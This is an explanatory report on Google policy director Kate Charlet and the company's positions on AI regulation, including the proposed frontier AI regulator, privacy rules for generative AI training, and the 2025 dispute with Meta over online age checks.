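# Kate Charlet at Google: positions on AI security, safety policy and AI regulation

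## Kate Charlet's job at Google and the company's line on AI regulation

Kate Charlet is Google's senior director for privacy, safety and security policy. She leads the teams that present the company's case on those subjects to governments and regulators, and joined Google after a career in US defence policy. Since 2024 she has publicly presented Google's position on how privacy rules should apply to generative AI (models that learn patterns from large amounts of data and produce new text, images, audio or code), who should check children's ages online, and how AI changes the contest between hackers and defenders.

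### Career and role

*Kate Charlet*, a speaker profile from IAPP, the association for privacy professionals, lists her responsibilities as privacy, security, children's policy and government access to data. Government access concerns when a state can obtain what a company holds about its users. Her team is a global group of subject specialists in Google's Government Affairs and Public Policy department.

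Charlet spent a decade as a US civil servant before joining the private sector. Charlet directed strategic planning on the White House National Security Council, was country director for Afghanistan, and served as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. Charlet then became the first head of the technology and international affairs program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Charlet's title at Google has changed over time. *Kate Charlet*, an undated American University profile, gives it as "Director for Data Governance". *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's transcript of a June 2026 briefing, gives it as "Senior Director" in the speaker list.

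A corporate policy director's job is both external and internal. Google's global head of privacy policy, for example, leads the company's work with policymakers around the world and advises its senior management, according to IAPP's *Lanah Kammourieh Donnelly*. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Khaliah Barnes* more bluntly describes the work of a manager in the same department, who handles user safety on Android and Chrome, as "public policy and advocacy strategy". Several of these people once worked for the institutions they now try to persuade. Barnes worked at the Justice Department, and Sarah Holland, who works on sensitive data in the privacy, safety and security team, negotiated bills as a Senate adviser, according to CPDP's *Sarah Holland*.

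### The public record

Charlet's fullest statements are two posts on Google's blog, both signed as global director. In *Designing for privacy in an AI world*, Charlet (2024) introduced the company's working paper on generative AI and privacy. In *An age assurance tool for Europe and beyond*, Charlet (2025) discussed age assurance, meaning any method of finding out or estimating a user's age, and criticised a proposal that Meta supports. The 2026 briefing is the only event in the table below with a transcript of Charlet speaking.

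| Date | Occasion | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | IAPP Global Privacy Summit: "Codes of Conduct: Revamping the Global Privacy Environment" | Title |
| 4 June 2024 | Charlet on generative AI and privacy | Full text |
| 2024 | IAPP AI Governance Global: "The Road to Accountable AI: Emerging Best Practices and the Regulatory View" | Title |
| April 2025 | IAPP Global Privacy Summit: "Tech in a New Era" | Title, and probably a short report of the panel |
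| 13 June 2025 | Charlet on age checks | Full text |
| June 2025 | IAPP Navigate retreat: "Navigate Digital Risk Index: Geopolitics and Tech Sovereignty" | Title |
| 12 June 2026 | Briefing for congressional staff on AI and cybersecurity | Transcript |

IAPP lists the titles of the talks but not what Charlet said in them. The session on accountable AI would bear most directly on AI regulation, but its title gives only the subject. The same is true of the retreat. In IAPP's *Navigate Digital Risk Index* (2025), more than 600 people who work on digital governance ranked the risks they saw, with privacy and data protection first at 58 per cent. The survey does not indicate which risks concern Charlet.

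The 2025 summit session is slightly better documented. Charlet sat on a panel about technology in a changing political era, very likely the session that IAPP lists as "Tech in a New Era", with Kate Goodloe of the software trade group BSA and Amanda Kane Rapp of the data company Palantir. Celeste Valentino of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *FPF Experts Take The Stage at the 2025 IAPP Global Privacy Summit* (2025) that the panellists agreed privacy would still matter to technology companies whoever was in government. They also discussed interoperability, model transparency and how governments buy and try out IT tools. Valentino attributes none of this to Charlet individually, so her report shows at most that Charlet joined a rather uncontroversial consensus.

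### Whose position a statement expresses

Public statements by someone in Charlet's job are good evidence of what the company wants but weak evidence of what the person believes. Both signed posts appear on Google's site and use the phrases "we argue", "we endorse" and "we urge". Others at Google also make these arguments. In June 2025 Charlet endorsed a "risk-based approach" to age checks. Five months later Annette Kroeber-Riel, Google's head of government affairs in Europe, described the same approach in more detail in *A conversation on smarter and safer age assurance for Europe* (2025).

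Similar phrases also recur across Google's publications. The 2024 post has a passage headed "Achieving privacy through innovation". In March 2026 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, used the phrase "privacy by innovation" in a speech at IAPP's summit, which he adapted for the blog as *Evolving expectations of what's possible* (Walker, 2026). Three months later, the phrase appeared in a Google white paper with no named author. Because two executives and an unsigned company paper share the idea, it can safely be attributed to Google.

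There is no such cross-check for Charlet's private beliefs. Charlet may hold all of these views, may have originated some, or may have argued against others in meetings, and the published texts would look the same. A signed post or a remark in the 2026 transcript therefore counts as Charlet speaking for Google. An unsigned paper counts as Google's, without assuming that Charlet wrote it. A statement by Walker or Kroeber-Riel counts as that person's own, even where Charlet's posts agree with it.

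### Three terms in the debate

Personal data is information that can reasonably be linked to a particular person. This includes a name, and it can include a record with the name removed if the remaining details are enough to identify someone.

Data minimisation is the privacy principle that an organisation should process only the personal data its purpose requires. For example, a website that has to keep out under-18s needs to know only whether each visitor is at least 18, so it should not collect birth dates or home addresses. The principle is easiest to apply when the purpose is narrow, so it is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model.

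Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses that could do more harm. Kroeber-Riel gives the example of light age checks for news, education or travel sites and stronger ones for adult content or alcohol sales. This approach spares harmless uses from heavy requirements, but somebody has to rank the harms, and that ranking largely determines how strict the rules are for each use. Much of the argument over Google's own AI proposals is about that ranking.

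### Google's line on AI regulation

The company's general position on AI law comes mainly from Walker. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations describes Walker as responsible for public policy, legal, regulatory and compliance issues, so Charlet's field falls within Walker's responsibilities. In June 2024, as legislators from Connecticut to California were drafting AI bills, Walker (2024) repeated an existing company slogan in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate ...". With this slogan, Google accepts that there will be AI law but remains free to oppose any particular law as badly made, so its specific position has to come from the principles.

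Walker's first principle is to support responsible innovation by spending on safeguards as well as research. The second is to regulate what AI systems produce rather than the underlying computer science. On copyright, Walker defends fair use and similar exceptions for publicly available data, but would let website owners opt out of AI training through machine-readable tools. The fourth principle is to fill gaps in existing law without duplicating it, because Walker reasons that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. Walker would have existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, arguing that a general-purpose technology no more needs its own regulator than engines need a "Department of Engines". A central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, would give those agencies technical expertise. The seventh principle calls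 for a national approach consistent with international standards. Walker counted more than 600 AI bills in the US states at the time.

The second principle is similar to a position in Charlet's post from three weeks earlier, which favours privacy safeguards at the application level, meaning in the product a person uses rather than in the training of the model behind it. The principle also suits a company that trains large models on public web data, since rules about outputs place few restrictions on training.

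By June 2026 Google wanted a new regulator, which sits awkwardly with the 2024 list. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), the unsigned white paper, divides AI into two categories. Widely deployed AI, such as ordinary chatbots, would stay under existing law, amended where necessary. Frontier models, the most capable ones, would come under a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Google would treat them separately because, it says, recent advances in cybersecurity and biology have made them a question of national security.

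The main precedent is FINRA, the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would likewise fund the FARO, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google accepts a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training, as a first test of whether a model counts as "frontier". The company thinks this is a poor measure of risk and wants NIST or the FARO to replace it promptly with a test of whether a model can meaningfully assist cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

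Each member would publish a safety framework that sets risk thresholds and the measures to take at each one, along with plans for securing the model and responding to incidents. Once a year, an independent auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework. The company could respond to the findings before the auditor finalised the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest that it had followed the framework and tested the model properly. Audits of the models themselves would begin later, once the FARO had adopted technical benchmarks. Until then, an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures without assessing whether they were adequate.

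It is unclear how binding all this would be. The white paper says that FINRA and similar bodies enforce binding rules on their members, and that labs could eventually be required to submit to the deeper audits. But Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits "voluntary".

For AI below the frontier, Google prefers existing law but also supports some new duties. It asks for federal rules that would require chatbots to state regularly that they are not people, ban game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use by children, and require a set response when a user raises self-harm. It also wants mandatory watermarking or similar labelling of AI-generated media. On privacy, Charlet's own field, Google proposes incentives for privacy-enhancing technologies and new technical standards, but no mandate comparable to the ones for children. It also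 suggests that the privacy community explore how to build data minimisation into AI agents.

### A criticism, and Walker's answer

Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, takes the plan seriously but objects to the boundaries it sets. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) writes that the regulated companies would pay for the regulator, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Under the white paper's proposal, the board would also weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". A regulator must be able to hold back a model when the evidence is incomplete, and Gondwe fears that under such a mandate any delay would look like damage to the national interest.

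Gondwe also objects to Google's position that existing law should cover everyday AI systems. Most such law requires a specific act, an injured person and a responsible institution, and Gondwe argues that in much AI harm none of these is clear. Chatbots may summarise a local newspaper's reporting until it loses its readers and advertising, without plainly copying an article. An employer's software may rank applicants, assign shifts and recommend dismissals, with each decision too small to contest. For the FARO, Gondwe proposes a public-interest majority on the board, legally required funding administered by an independent party, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies. For everyday AI, Gondwe proposes rules on who controls data and who can appeal an automated decision.

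Walker had addressed part of this six days before Gondwe's article appeared, in a conversation published as Frazier and Walker (2026) in *Scaling Laws*. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas who hosts a podcast on AI policy, asked whether the FARO was a "regulatory moat", a set of rules that protects the incumbents who helped write it. Frazier added that FINRA had drawn complaints of being too detached from government and that the SEC had since tightened its control over it, so a FARO might become another slow agency. Walker called these the right questions and said the designers should learn from earlier bodies about boards and incentives. Walker thought the most important thing was to have scientific standards that change as fast as the technology, which only people at the cutting edge could write. Walker described the approach as "light-touch regulation" and said it would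 complement, not replace, testing by classified government agencies.

That is a fair case for industry expertise, which Gondwe accepts that regulators need. It is weaker on independence, because hiring good engineers at market salaries does not determine who holds a majority of votes on the board, and neither Walker nor the white paper gives a number. On everyday AI, Walker told Frazier that existing bodies of law were foundations to update and that there was no need for "an entirely new regime". Under that approach, Gondwe's newspaper would still have to find a law that somebody had broken.

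## Privacy rules for generative AI: the June 2024 working paper

On 4 June 2024 Google published a working paper on generative AI and privacy, which Charlet introduced in a signed blog post. The paper makes a detailed case for application-level safeguards and calls for privacy law to leave developers free to train models on public data.

Google's *Generative AI and Privacy* (2024) lists no author, and Charlet calls it "our" paper in her post. But CryptoSlate names Charlet as the author in *Google publishes new policy paper emphasizing privacy in AI development*. The site also prints a paraphrase of her post's opening lines as a direct quotation.

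### From the open web to a chatbot's answer

Google describes what happens to personal data in four stages. Developers first collect millions or billions of items, including web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. Google says personal data is a very small part of the total. It includes biographies on Wikipedia, job histories on professional sites and newspaper comment on living people. Developers then remove junk pages and duplicate text. Removing duplicates also helps privacy, because a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data.

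In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word, such as "roll" rather than "shoelace" after "rock and". This produces parameters, which are numbers that encode statistical relationships in the data. Google calls the process "agnostic" about whether an item is personal, because it treats a name like any other word.

Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular use with more specialised data, which can be more personal than data from the open web. A business customer may add its own documents, and Google says it may use people's feedback and their conversations with its Gemini chatbot.

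In the finished product, users type in their own personal data, and the model may produce personal data about other people. Google's controls at this stage include automatic deletion of Gemini activity (after 18 months by default in 2024) and output filters, which check an answer before the user sees it. In one possible filter Google outlines, a classifier would estimate whether a query probably contains a person's name, and then whether that person is a public figure. If the person is private, the product could decline to answer. The product would also check for approved removal requests and try to suppress any matching answer.

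### What Google asks for

The paper ends with four recommendations. In the first, on balancing benefits and risks, Google accepts that existing privacy principles apply to generative AI but wants regulators to weigh them against medical, scientific and economic gains. It also wants countries to align their rules and to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

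The second recommendation is to focus privacy standards on the outputs of AI products. The third is to protect access to publicly available data. Google asks the "privacy community", meaning regulators, campaigners and companies, not to use privacy law to restrict the processing of public data. This is the most far-reaching of the four recommendations because it would leave privacy regulators little say over web scraping, the automated copying of web pages.

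The paper's last recommendation is to research how AI can serve privacy. Google suggests that AI tools could sort privacy complaints from large numbers of users, spot breaches of privacy rules and help with cyber defence. The paper also promotes privacy-enhancing technologies such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to a computation so that the result reveals little about any one person. Google suggests that regulators could lower fines for organisations that use these technologies. Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025) asks governments to adopt them too and to pay for research.

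### The case for safeguards at the application level

Google's argument starts with the harm, which occurs when a chatbot answers a user, for example by revealing a private person's phone number or inventing a scandal about them. Training alone usually discloses nothing. Companies also have the most tools at the product level, including filters, usage policies and deletion controls.

Google then gives reasons for not intervening earlier. Some personal data improves models. Charlet's example is that it helps them understand names from different cultures, which reduces bias. In Charlet's words, the models are "not 'databases'", and identifying people is not their purpose. Filters that strip personal data from training material also remove useful data. Nobody knows how to reliably remove the influence of someone's data once a model has learned from it, a problem called machine unlearning.

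Charlet states the conclusion more strongly than the paper does. Google writes that "in general" privacy controls should focus on the application level, while Charlet calls this both "the most feasible approach" and "the most effective one". The difficulty of filtering and unlearning supports her claim about feasibility, but it is not evidence that output safeguards work.

A test from November 2026 supports Google's position on where harm occurs but not on how well the safeguards work. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) examines memory features, which let a chatbot retain facts about its user between conversations. When Gemini sent emails on a user's behalf, it disclosed 71 per cent of the stored attributes to the recipient at least once, although the conversations had not supplied them. The disclosures included a home address, an immigration status and medical details. Gemini exposed only about 10 per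 cent of formal identifiers. The researchers describe the email test as a proof of concept, and the data came from the user's stored memory rather than training. Even so, the test concerns the level at which Charlet expects safeguards to be most effective.

### Do models store personal data?

Google's measurements are the best evidence for the "not databases" premise. They use a common method: researchers give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report, Google counts a passage as exactly memorised if every token (a word or word fragment) matches, and as approximately memorised if up to a tenth differs. Google then ran a detection tool over the passages that the Gemini 2 family had memorised and found no personal information. The tool's broad rules tend to flag too much, which makes this result more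 convincing. Google reports the same result for its downloadable Gemma 3 models in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

Google ran these tests on its own models, and it concludes only that the rate was below its detection thresholds. The method also detects only near-verbatim text, so it would miss a private fact that a model discloses in different words.

Outside researchers have shown that models can store long passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without the researchers having to bypass its safeguards. Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The study concerns copyright, and a famous novel exists online in many copies, so the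 results are weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce an obscure person's address.

*CoRTeC* (2026) used data closer to personal records in its tests: Adult, a standard teaching dataset of anonymised US census records whose opening lines appear in many tutorials. Given the header and the first characters of row 1, Gemini 3.6 Flash reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly. It completed none of the 25 rows tested at random positions further into the file.

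These results suggest that models store text that appears many times in their training data and retain little of the rest. That is reassuring for most people, but less so for someone whose address or arrest appears on hundreds of websites. However, King and Saade (2026) note in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, a Stanford University policy brief, that models may also be more likely to memorise unusual data and data used late in training. Fine-tuning is the last stage of training, and Google may use people's conversations for it.

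In Europe, the comparison with a database does not settle the legal question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, writes in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. In the board's view, the answer depends on whether someone could get the data out by means they are reasonably likely to use.

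### What filters cost

Google supports its second premise with an example. While considering a filter for one kind of identifier, it found that the identifier had the same format as the four coordinates that describe a two-dimensional box. Filtering out every match would have removed data the model needed to learn geometry.

An illustrative calculation, with invented numbers, shows how quickly such errors add up. Suppose that a training set holds a billion strings of characters, of which one million are real identifiers. A filter with a false positive rate of 1 per cent wrongly flags one in every hundred of the others:

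0.01 × 999,000,000 = 9,990,000

The filter removes about ten million harmless strings. Even if it also catches every real identifier, roughly ten of every eleven deletions are mistakes.

But those ten million strings are only 1 per cent of the harmless data. If the loss is spread evenly, it might make little difference to the model. It does serious damage if the errors fall on one kind of data, as in the coordinates case. Google noticed that clash while it was still considering the filter. Developers who test a filter before using it can sometimes write an exception.

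Google accepts some filtering. The paper says that removing identity documents and payment card details from training data will make sense "in some cases". It also cites the French privacy regulator, CNIL, for the view that data minimisation permits very large training sets, although CNIL also says developers should avoid unnecessary personal data. The dispute is therefore over how much to filter and whether the law should require it.

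Names are harder to remove from training data because, as Google points out, a model learns very little from a sentence like "X went to X's house while X was visiting X". The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones, which would keep the sentence readable. That works poorly for historical events, where a model has to learn who did what, so a developer would want to keep the names of public figures and replace the others. Google says it can be difficult or impossible for a model to identify whether a word is a name, yet the output filter Google proposes depends on a classifier that recognises names and separates public figures from private people.

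This apparent inconsistency has a reasonable defence. A mistake by an output filter affects one answer, and the company can correct the filter the next day. A mistake in the training data affects everything built on the model, and correcting it may require retraining. That justifies filtering training data cautiously, but not leaving card numbers in it.

Google's researchers have since described the trade-off in milder terms. Terzis (2025) argues in *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI* that privacy protections are "not inherently at odds with utility" and that companies can build them in from the start.

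### Taking data back out

The premise about unlearning has held up best. In 2024 Google called removing particular examples from a trained model "an unsolved computer science research problem". Developers struggle even to identify which training data led to a given answer. They could retrain the model without the data, but that would be very expensive.

Two years later, researchers still describe the problem in much the same way. *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) calls retraining from scratch "often computationally infeasible" and clean removal difficult, because large models often encode so much of their training set. Two other 2026 papers are *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, which examines whether private information can be recovered after unlearning, and *PrivUn*, whose subtitle refers to "shallow forgetting".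 Google's current policy page, *Generative AI and Privacy policy recommendations*, lists among its studies a paper titled "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think", by researchers at Google, Cornell and elsewhere.

King and Saade agree with Google that data is hard to remove from a model. They write that retraining without the data is the only certain way to remove it, and that this is impractical today, though it may become cheaper. They see this difficulty as a reason to keep personal data out of the model in the first place, while Google sees it as a reason to control the model's output.

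Their conclusion follows more naturally from the premise. If a mistake is nearly irreversible, it is better to prevent it than to try to correct it later, unless prevention does more harm than it avoids. Google's argument therefore depends heavily on its claim about the drawbacks of filters. It supports that claim with one good example but doesn't measure how filters affect a finished model.

### Would limits on public data help bad actors?

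Google also defends its third recommendation on security grounds. It argues that criminal organisations and hostile intelligence services will ignore privacy law, so restrictions on public data would let them build "more powerful models than rule-bound companies". The paper cites no source for this claim.

The claim is plausible for a hostile state with plenty of money and computing power, which could train on data that a European or American company had to leave out. It is much weaker for criminal gangs, because training a large model is expensive and obeying privacy law is only one of the costs. Google describes retraining as "extremely resource intensive".

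The effect on security would also depend on how much data a privacy law restricted. Closing most of the public web to developers would probably weaken their models, but a rule against training on payment card numbers would hardly change the balance between Google and a foreign intelligence service. Google estimates that personal data is a very small fraction of training data, though it calls that fraction critical to accuracy. Supporting the security argument would require evidence that losing some of this data reduces law-abiding companies' capability by more than their other advantages increase it.

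### Europe's regulators and lawmakers

The EDPB adopted its opinion in December 2024 in reply to questions from the Irish regulator. The opinion addresses the same issues as Google's paper but is not a response to it.

The result partly favors Google. The board confirms that developers may be able to rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that does not require people's consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. To use it, a company must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The board lists output filters among the measures that can help with that last test.

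But the EDPB does not accept protections at the application level as a substitute for protections during training. It tells regulators to examine how a developer chose its sources, what it filtered out and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and to ask whether a less intrusive method would have served the same purpose. The board notes that output measures may make a query less likely to produce personal data, but may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model. This matters for Gemma, which anyone can download and run without the filters in Google's own products.

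The difficulty of unlearning could also be expensive for developers. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

The opinion leaves most decisions to be made case by case. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and other lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird report that organisations welcomed the confirmation on legitimate interest but had hoped for more practical solutions.

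EU lawmakers have since moved closer to Google's position on training data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws meant to cut companies' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). A new GDPR article would expressly allow companies to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). Many developers already rely on that basis, so the change would mainly settle a legal dispute in their favour.

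The Council did not give companies everything. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that it kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the package had put in question. The text is not yet law, and negotiations will follow once the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

Critics object to the same feature that developers like. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"), expects the position to cause controversy. The privacy group noyb goes further, saying in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI". Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, had warned in September that everything people have ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game"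 for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). These critics are attacking the EU's plans, not Google's paper, but their objection also applies to the paper's third recommendation, because output filters do nothing for people who never agreed to the training.

### The Stanford brief and Google's best reply

King and Saade's April 2026 brief covers the same question without addressing Google's paper, and its priorities are nearly the reverse of Google's. King and Saade want developers, at a minimum, to remove identifying and other sensitive personal data before training. They would also require companies to disclose their data sources and to ask users' permission before training on their chats. They treat output suppression as a "supplementary line of defense".

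The working paper gives practical reasons for ranking filtering so low. A filter can recognise a Social Security number fairly easily, but information that is sensitive only in context, such as a remark about someone's mental health, is harder to detect. A filter strict enough to catch such remarks will also block harmless answers. Developers also have to keep a record of the information they want to suppress, which creates another store of private data.

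King and Saade give Google its best reply when they acknowledge in the brief that a model might still infer a fact that developers had removed, by combining other sources. A person's employer, home town and hobbies may be enough to identify them even if their name never appears in the training data. No filter on training data can prevent every inference of this kind, so a company has to check outputs even if it filters the data first.

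That reply implies that output safeguards are necessary but not sufficient. Google already covers both stages. According to its policy page, it cleans and deduplicates data before training, and it trains AI models with the help of differential privacy and federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without gathering their data in one place. The remaining dispute is whether the law should require every developer to take such steps. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how much a narrow filter, such as one for identity documents and card numbers, reduces the quality of a finished model. Google is in a good position to measure this, but the 2024 paper gives no figure.

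## Checking children's ages online: the June 2025 dispute with Meta

Laws that protect children online usually depend on someone knowing which users are children. A website or app can check its own users' ages. An app store can check each account holder once and pass the result to the apps that person downloads. An operating system, such as Android or Windows, can ask for an age when someone sets up a device and pass that information to the software on it.

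Google runs an app store and an operating system, while Meta mainly runs social networks, so each would have less to do if the other's products did the checking. The think tank interface attributes the companies' conflicting positions to their "different business interests", but the arguments should still be judged on their merits.

### Charlet's post of 13 June 2025

Charlet first discusses the European Commission, which was preparing guidelines on protecting minors under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Charlet writes, "We endorse the Commission's efforts on age assurance", and praises their risk-based approach. The post then promotes Credential Manager, an Android tool that lets a site request proof of age from a visitor's digital wallet.

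Charlet rejects two other models. She says that having operating systems verify ages for websites would mean "reengineering the protocols that have defined the decentralized web", with effects that are hard to predict. She objects that the app-store model, which Meta backs, "fails to cover desktop computers" and other devices that families share, and "could be ineffective against pre-installed apps, as Meta's often are". Her most serious objection is that it would require sharing "granular age band data with millions of developers who don't need it".

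PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that the proposal "proves" ineffective against pre-installed apps, whereas Charlet had said only that it "could be". The same article quotes Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, who was "furious" about a Meta advertisement and wished the company had spent the money on building an age check. Her quoted remarks do not mention Google or endorse its tool.

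### An age check with a zero-knowledge proof

Credential Manager uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else. A government or another trusted body issues the credential after establishing the person's age, so Google does not have to. PPC Land reports that Google has arranged for customers of Sparkasse, the German savings bank network, to use credentials from their bank.

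The credential is then stored in a wallet or age-verification app on the person's phone. When the person opens a site for adults, the site requests proof through Credential Manager that the visitor is over 18. The wallet returns a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential with an early enough birth date. The site can check the proof without seeing the person's birth date or name. The EU's own age-verification app works on the same principle, according to Euronews (2026): users establish their age, for example with official documents, and the app generates a proof to share with platforms.

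Even with this method, the bank or government still knows who its customer is, and a social network may already have the person's name from the account. The method also did little for teenagers in 2025. Charlet says it could prove that someone was over 18, but younger age bands would need further work on standards and protections. A social network therefore could not use this proof to give 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds different settings.

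### Google's AI estimates of age

Google mostly tries to avoid asking users of its own services for documents. According to Kroeber-Riel, it has used machine learning to estimate ages in Europe since 2020. If a user declares an age of 18 or over, Google runs the account information through a model. If the model cannot confirm that the user is an adult, Google turns on protections such as SafeSearch, which filters explicit search results. An adult who wants mature content can verify their age with a selfie, a government ID or a credit card.

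Kroeber-Riel does not say how often the model mistakes a child for an adult or fails to recognise an adult. In a hypothetical case where a million people declare themselves adults and 50,000 of them are under 18, a model that classifies 90% of each group correctly would identify 45,000 minors but also flag 95,000 adults. Those adults would have to accept a restricted service or provide the kind of evidence that age estimation was meant to make unnecessary.

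Age estimation also favours companies that already know a lot about their users. Google can use information from a person's account, whereas a small site without accounts has little data to put into a model.

### What a weather app and a social network would receive

Three months before Charlet's post, Google proposed its own legislative model to American lawmakers. In *Google's legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*, Ghanem (2025), then a director of public policy at Google, accepted that app stores could provide age signals, but only to developers whose apps might be risky for minors, and only with permission from the user or a parent. He contrasted this with Utah's app-store bill, which he said would send children's age information to every developer. He wrote that a weather app "doesn't need to know if a user is a kid", while a social media app does.

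California later chose to have the operating system collect users' ages. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains that under the state's bill AB 1043, users give their age or birthday when they set up an account on a device. The operating system sorts them into one of four brackets (12 and under, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over) and sends the bracket to app stores and developers.

| Who checks | What a weather app receives | What a social network receives |
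|---|---|---|
| The app or site, using Credential Manager | Nothing, as it has no reason to ask | Proof that the user is over 18, or no proof |
| The app store, under Utah's bill as Ghanem describes it | The user's age category | The user's age category |
| The app store, under Google's March 2025 proposal | Nothing | An age signal, if the user or a parent agrees |
| The operating system, under California's AB 1043 | The user's age bracket | The user's age bracket |

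### How well Charlet's objections hold up

The point about desktop computers is sound, because a check in an app store doesn't cover a child who opens the same social network in a laptop's browser. Credential Manager also has gaps. Charlet describes it as infrastructure for Android devices, and a child who borrows a parent's phone could use the parent's proof of adulthood unless the wallet first requires a fingerprint or PIN. California's model covers computers as well as phones, so it does better on this point than either company's preferred system.

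Whether the objection about pre-installed apps holds depends on how a legislature writes the law. If the store checks age only at download, an app that came with the phone avoids the check. A law could close that gap by requiring the app to request an age signal when the user first opens it, so Charlet's "could be" was the right wording.

Sending age bands to millions of developers is the most serious problem, because a developer who receives "12 and under" learns which of its users are children. Ghanem complained that Utah's bill set no rules on how developers could use the information. Texas's similar law has some safeguards, including requirements to minimise data and encrypt personal data in transit, according to *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas versus Ken Paxton* (2026), an order from the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court. Encryption keeps out eavesdroppers, but it does not prevent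 misuse by a dishonest developer who is entitled to receive the data. The simplest protection is still to withhold age data from apps that have no use for it.

### Meta's case

Meta also cites privacy. Its global head of safety, Antigone Davis, wrote in 2023 that if the app store verified a teenager's age, individual apps would not have to collect sensitive identifying information, as Feiner reports in *Meta is trying to 'offload' kids safety onto app stores*. Davis was worried about how many companies would hold a copy of a child's ID, while Charlet was worried about how many would learn the child's age. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken Davis's argument because they let a site check age without collecting an ID, but they help only people with a suitable credential.

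Meta's best-known reply to Google came in March 2025 and was a response to Ghanem, not Charlet. Feiner quotes Meta spokesperson Jamie Radice welcoming "Google's concession" that it could share age information with developers. Radice then asked how Google would decide which of the millions of apps in its store were eligible to receive it. Charlet's post three months later did not answer that question.

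Radice also wanted app stores to get a parent's consent before a child could download any app. Another Meta spokesperson, Rachel Holland, said parents wanted a "one-stop-shop" and that 80 per cent of American parents thought app stores were best placed to provide it, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025). The figure comes from Meta, which has a stake in the question. The same article reports that Apple and Google had dozens of lobbyists in the states arguing that Meta was shirking its responsibility.

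The app-store model also has outside support. Thayer (2025), in a legal paper defending these laws, argues that Apple and Google should do the age-gating because they already control almost every route into the app economy. Kroeber-Riel makes the opposite case by analogy with a shop that sells alcohol, where the shop checks the buyer's age and nobody expects the credit card company to do it. The analogy works better for a single risky product than for a parent supervising forty apps.

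### Privacy and child-safety groups

Few privacy groups have taken either company's side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes age gates in general. In the group's article *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone*, Tsukayama (2026) writes that no available method is perfect at protecting private information, giving everyone access and handling sensitive data safely. This criticism also applies to Google's tools. The Next Web (2026) reports that some privacy advocates are concerned about the wider use of age checks, even those that use zero-knowledge proofs.

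Charlet endorsed the European Commission's draft guidelines, and the final version drew criticism when the Commission published it a month later. DSA Observatory's *The Commission's approach to age assurance* (2025) argues that the guidelines overstate how proportionate age verification and estimation are, and give too little weight to data protection concerns.

Child-safety groups were more supportive of California's plan. Common Sense Media called AB 1043 an important step that spreads responsibility across the industry, in a statement included in *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025), from the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Children Now also praised the bill, but as its sponsor it was not neutral.

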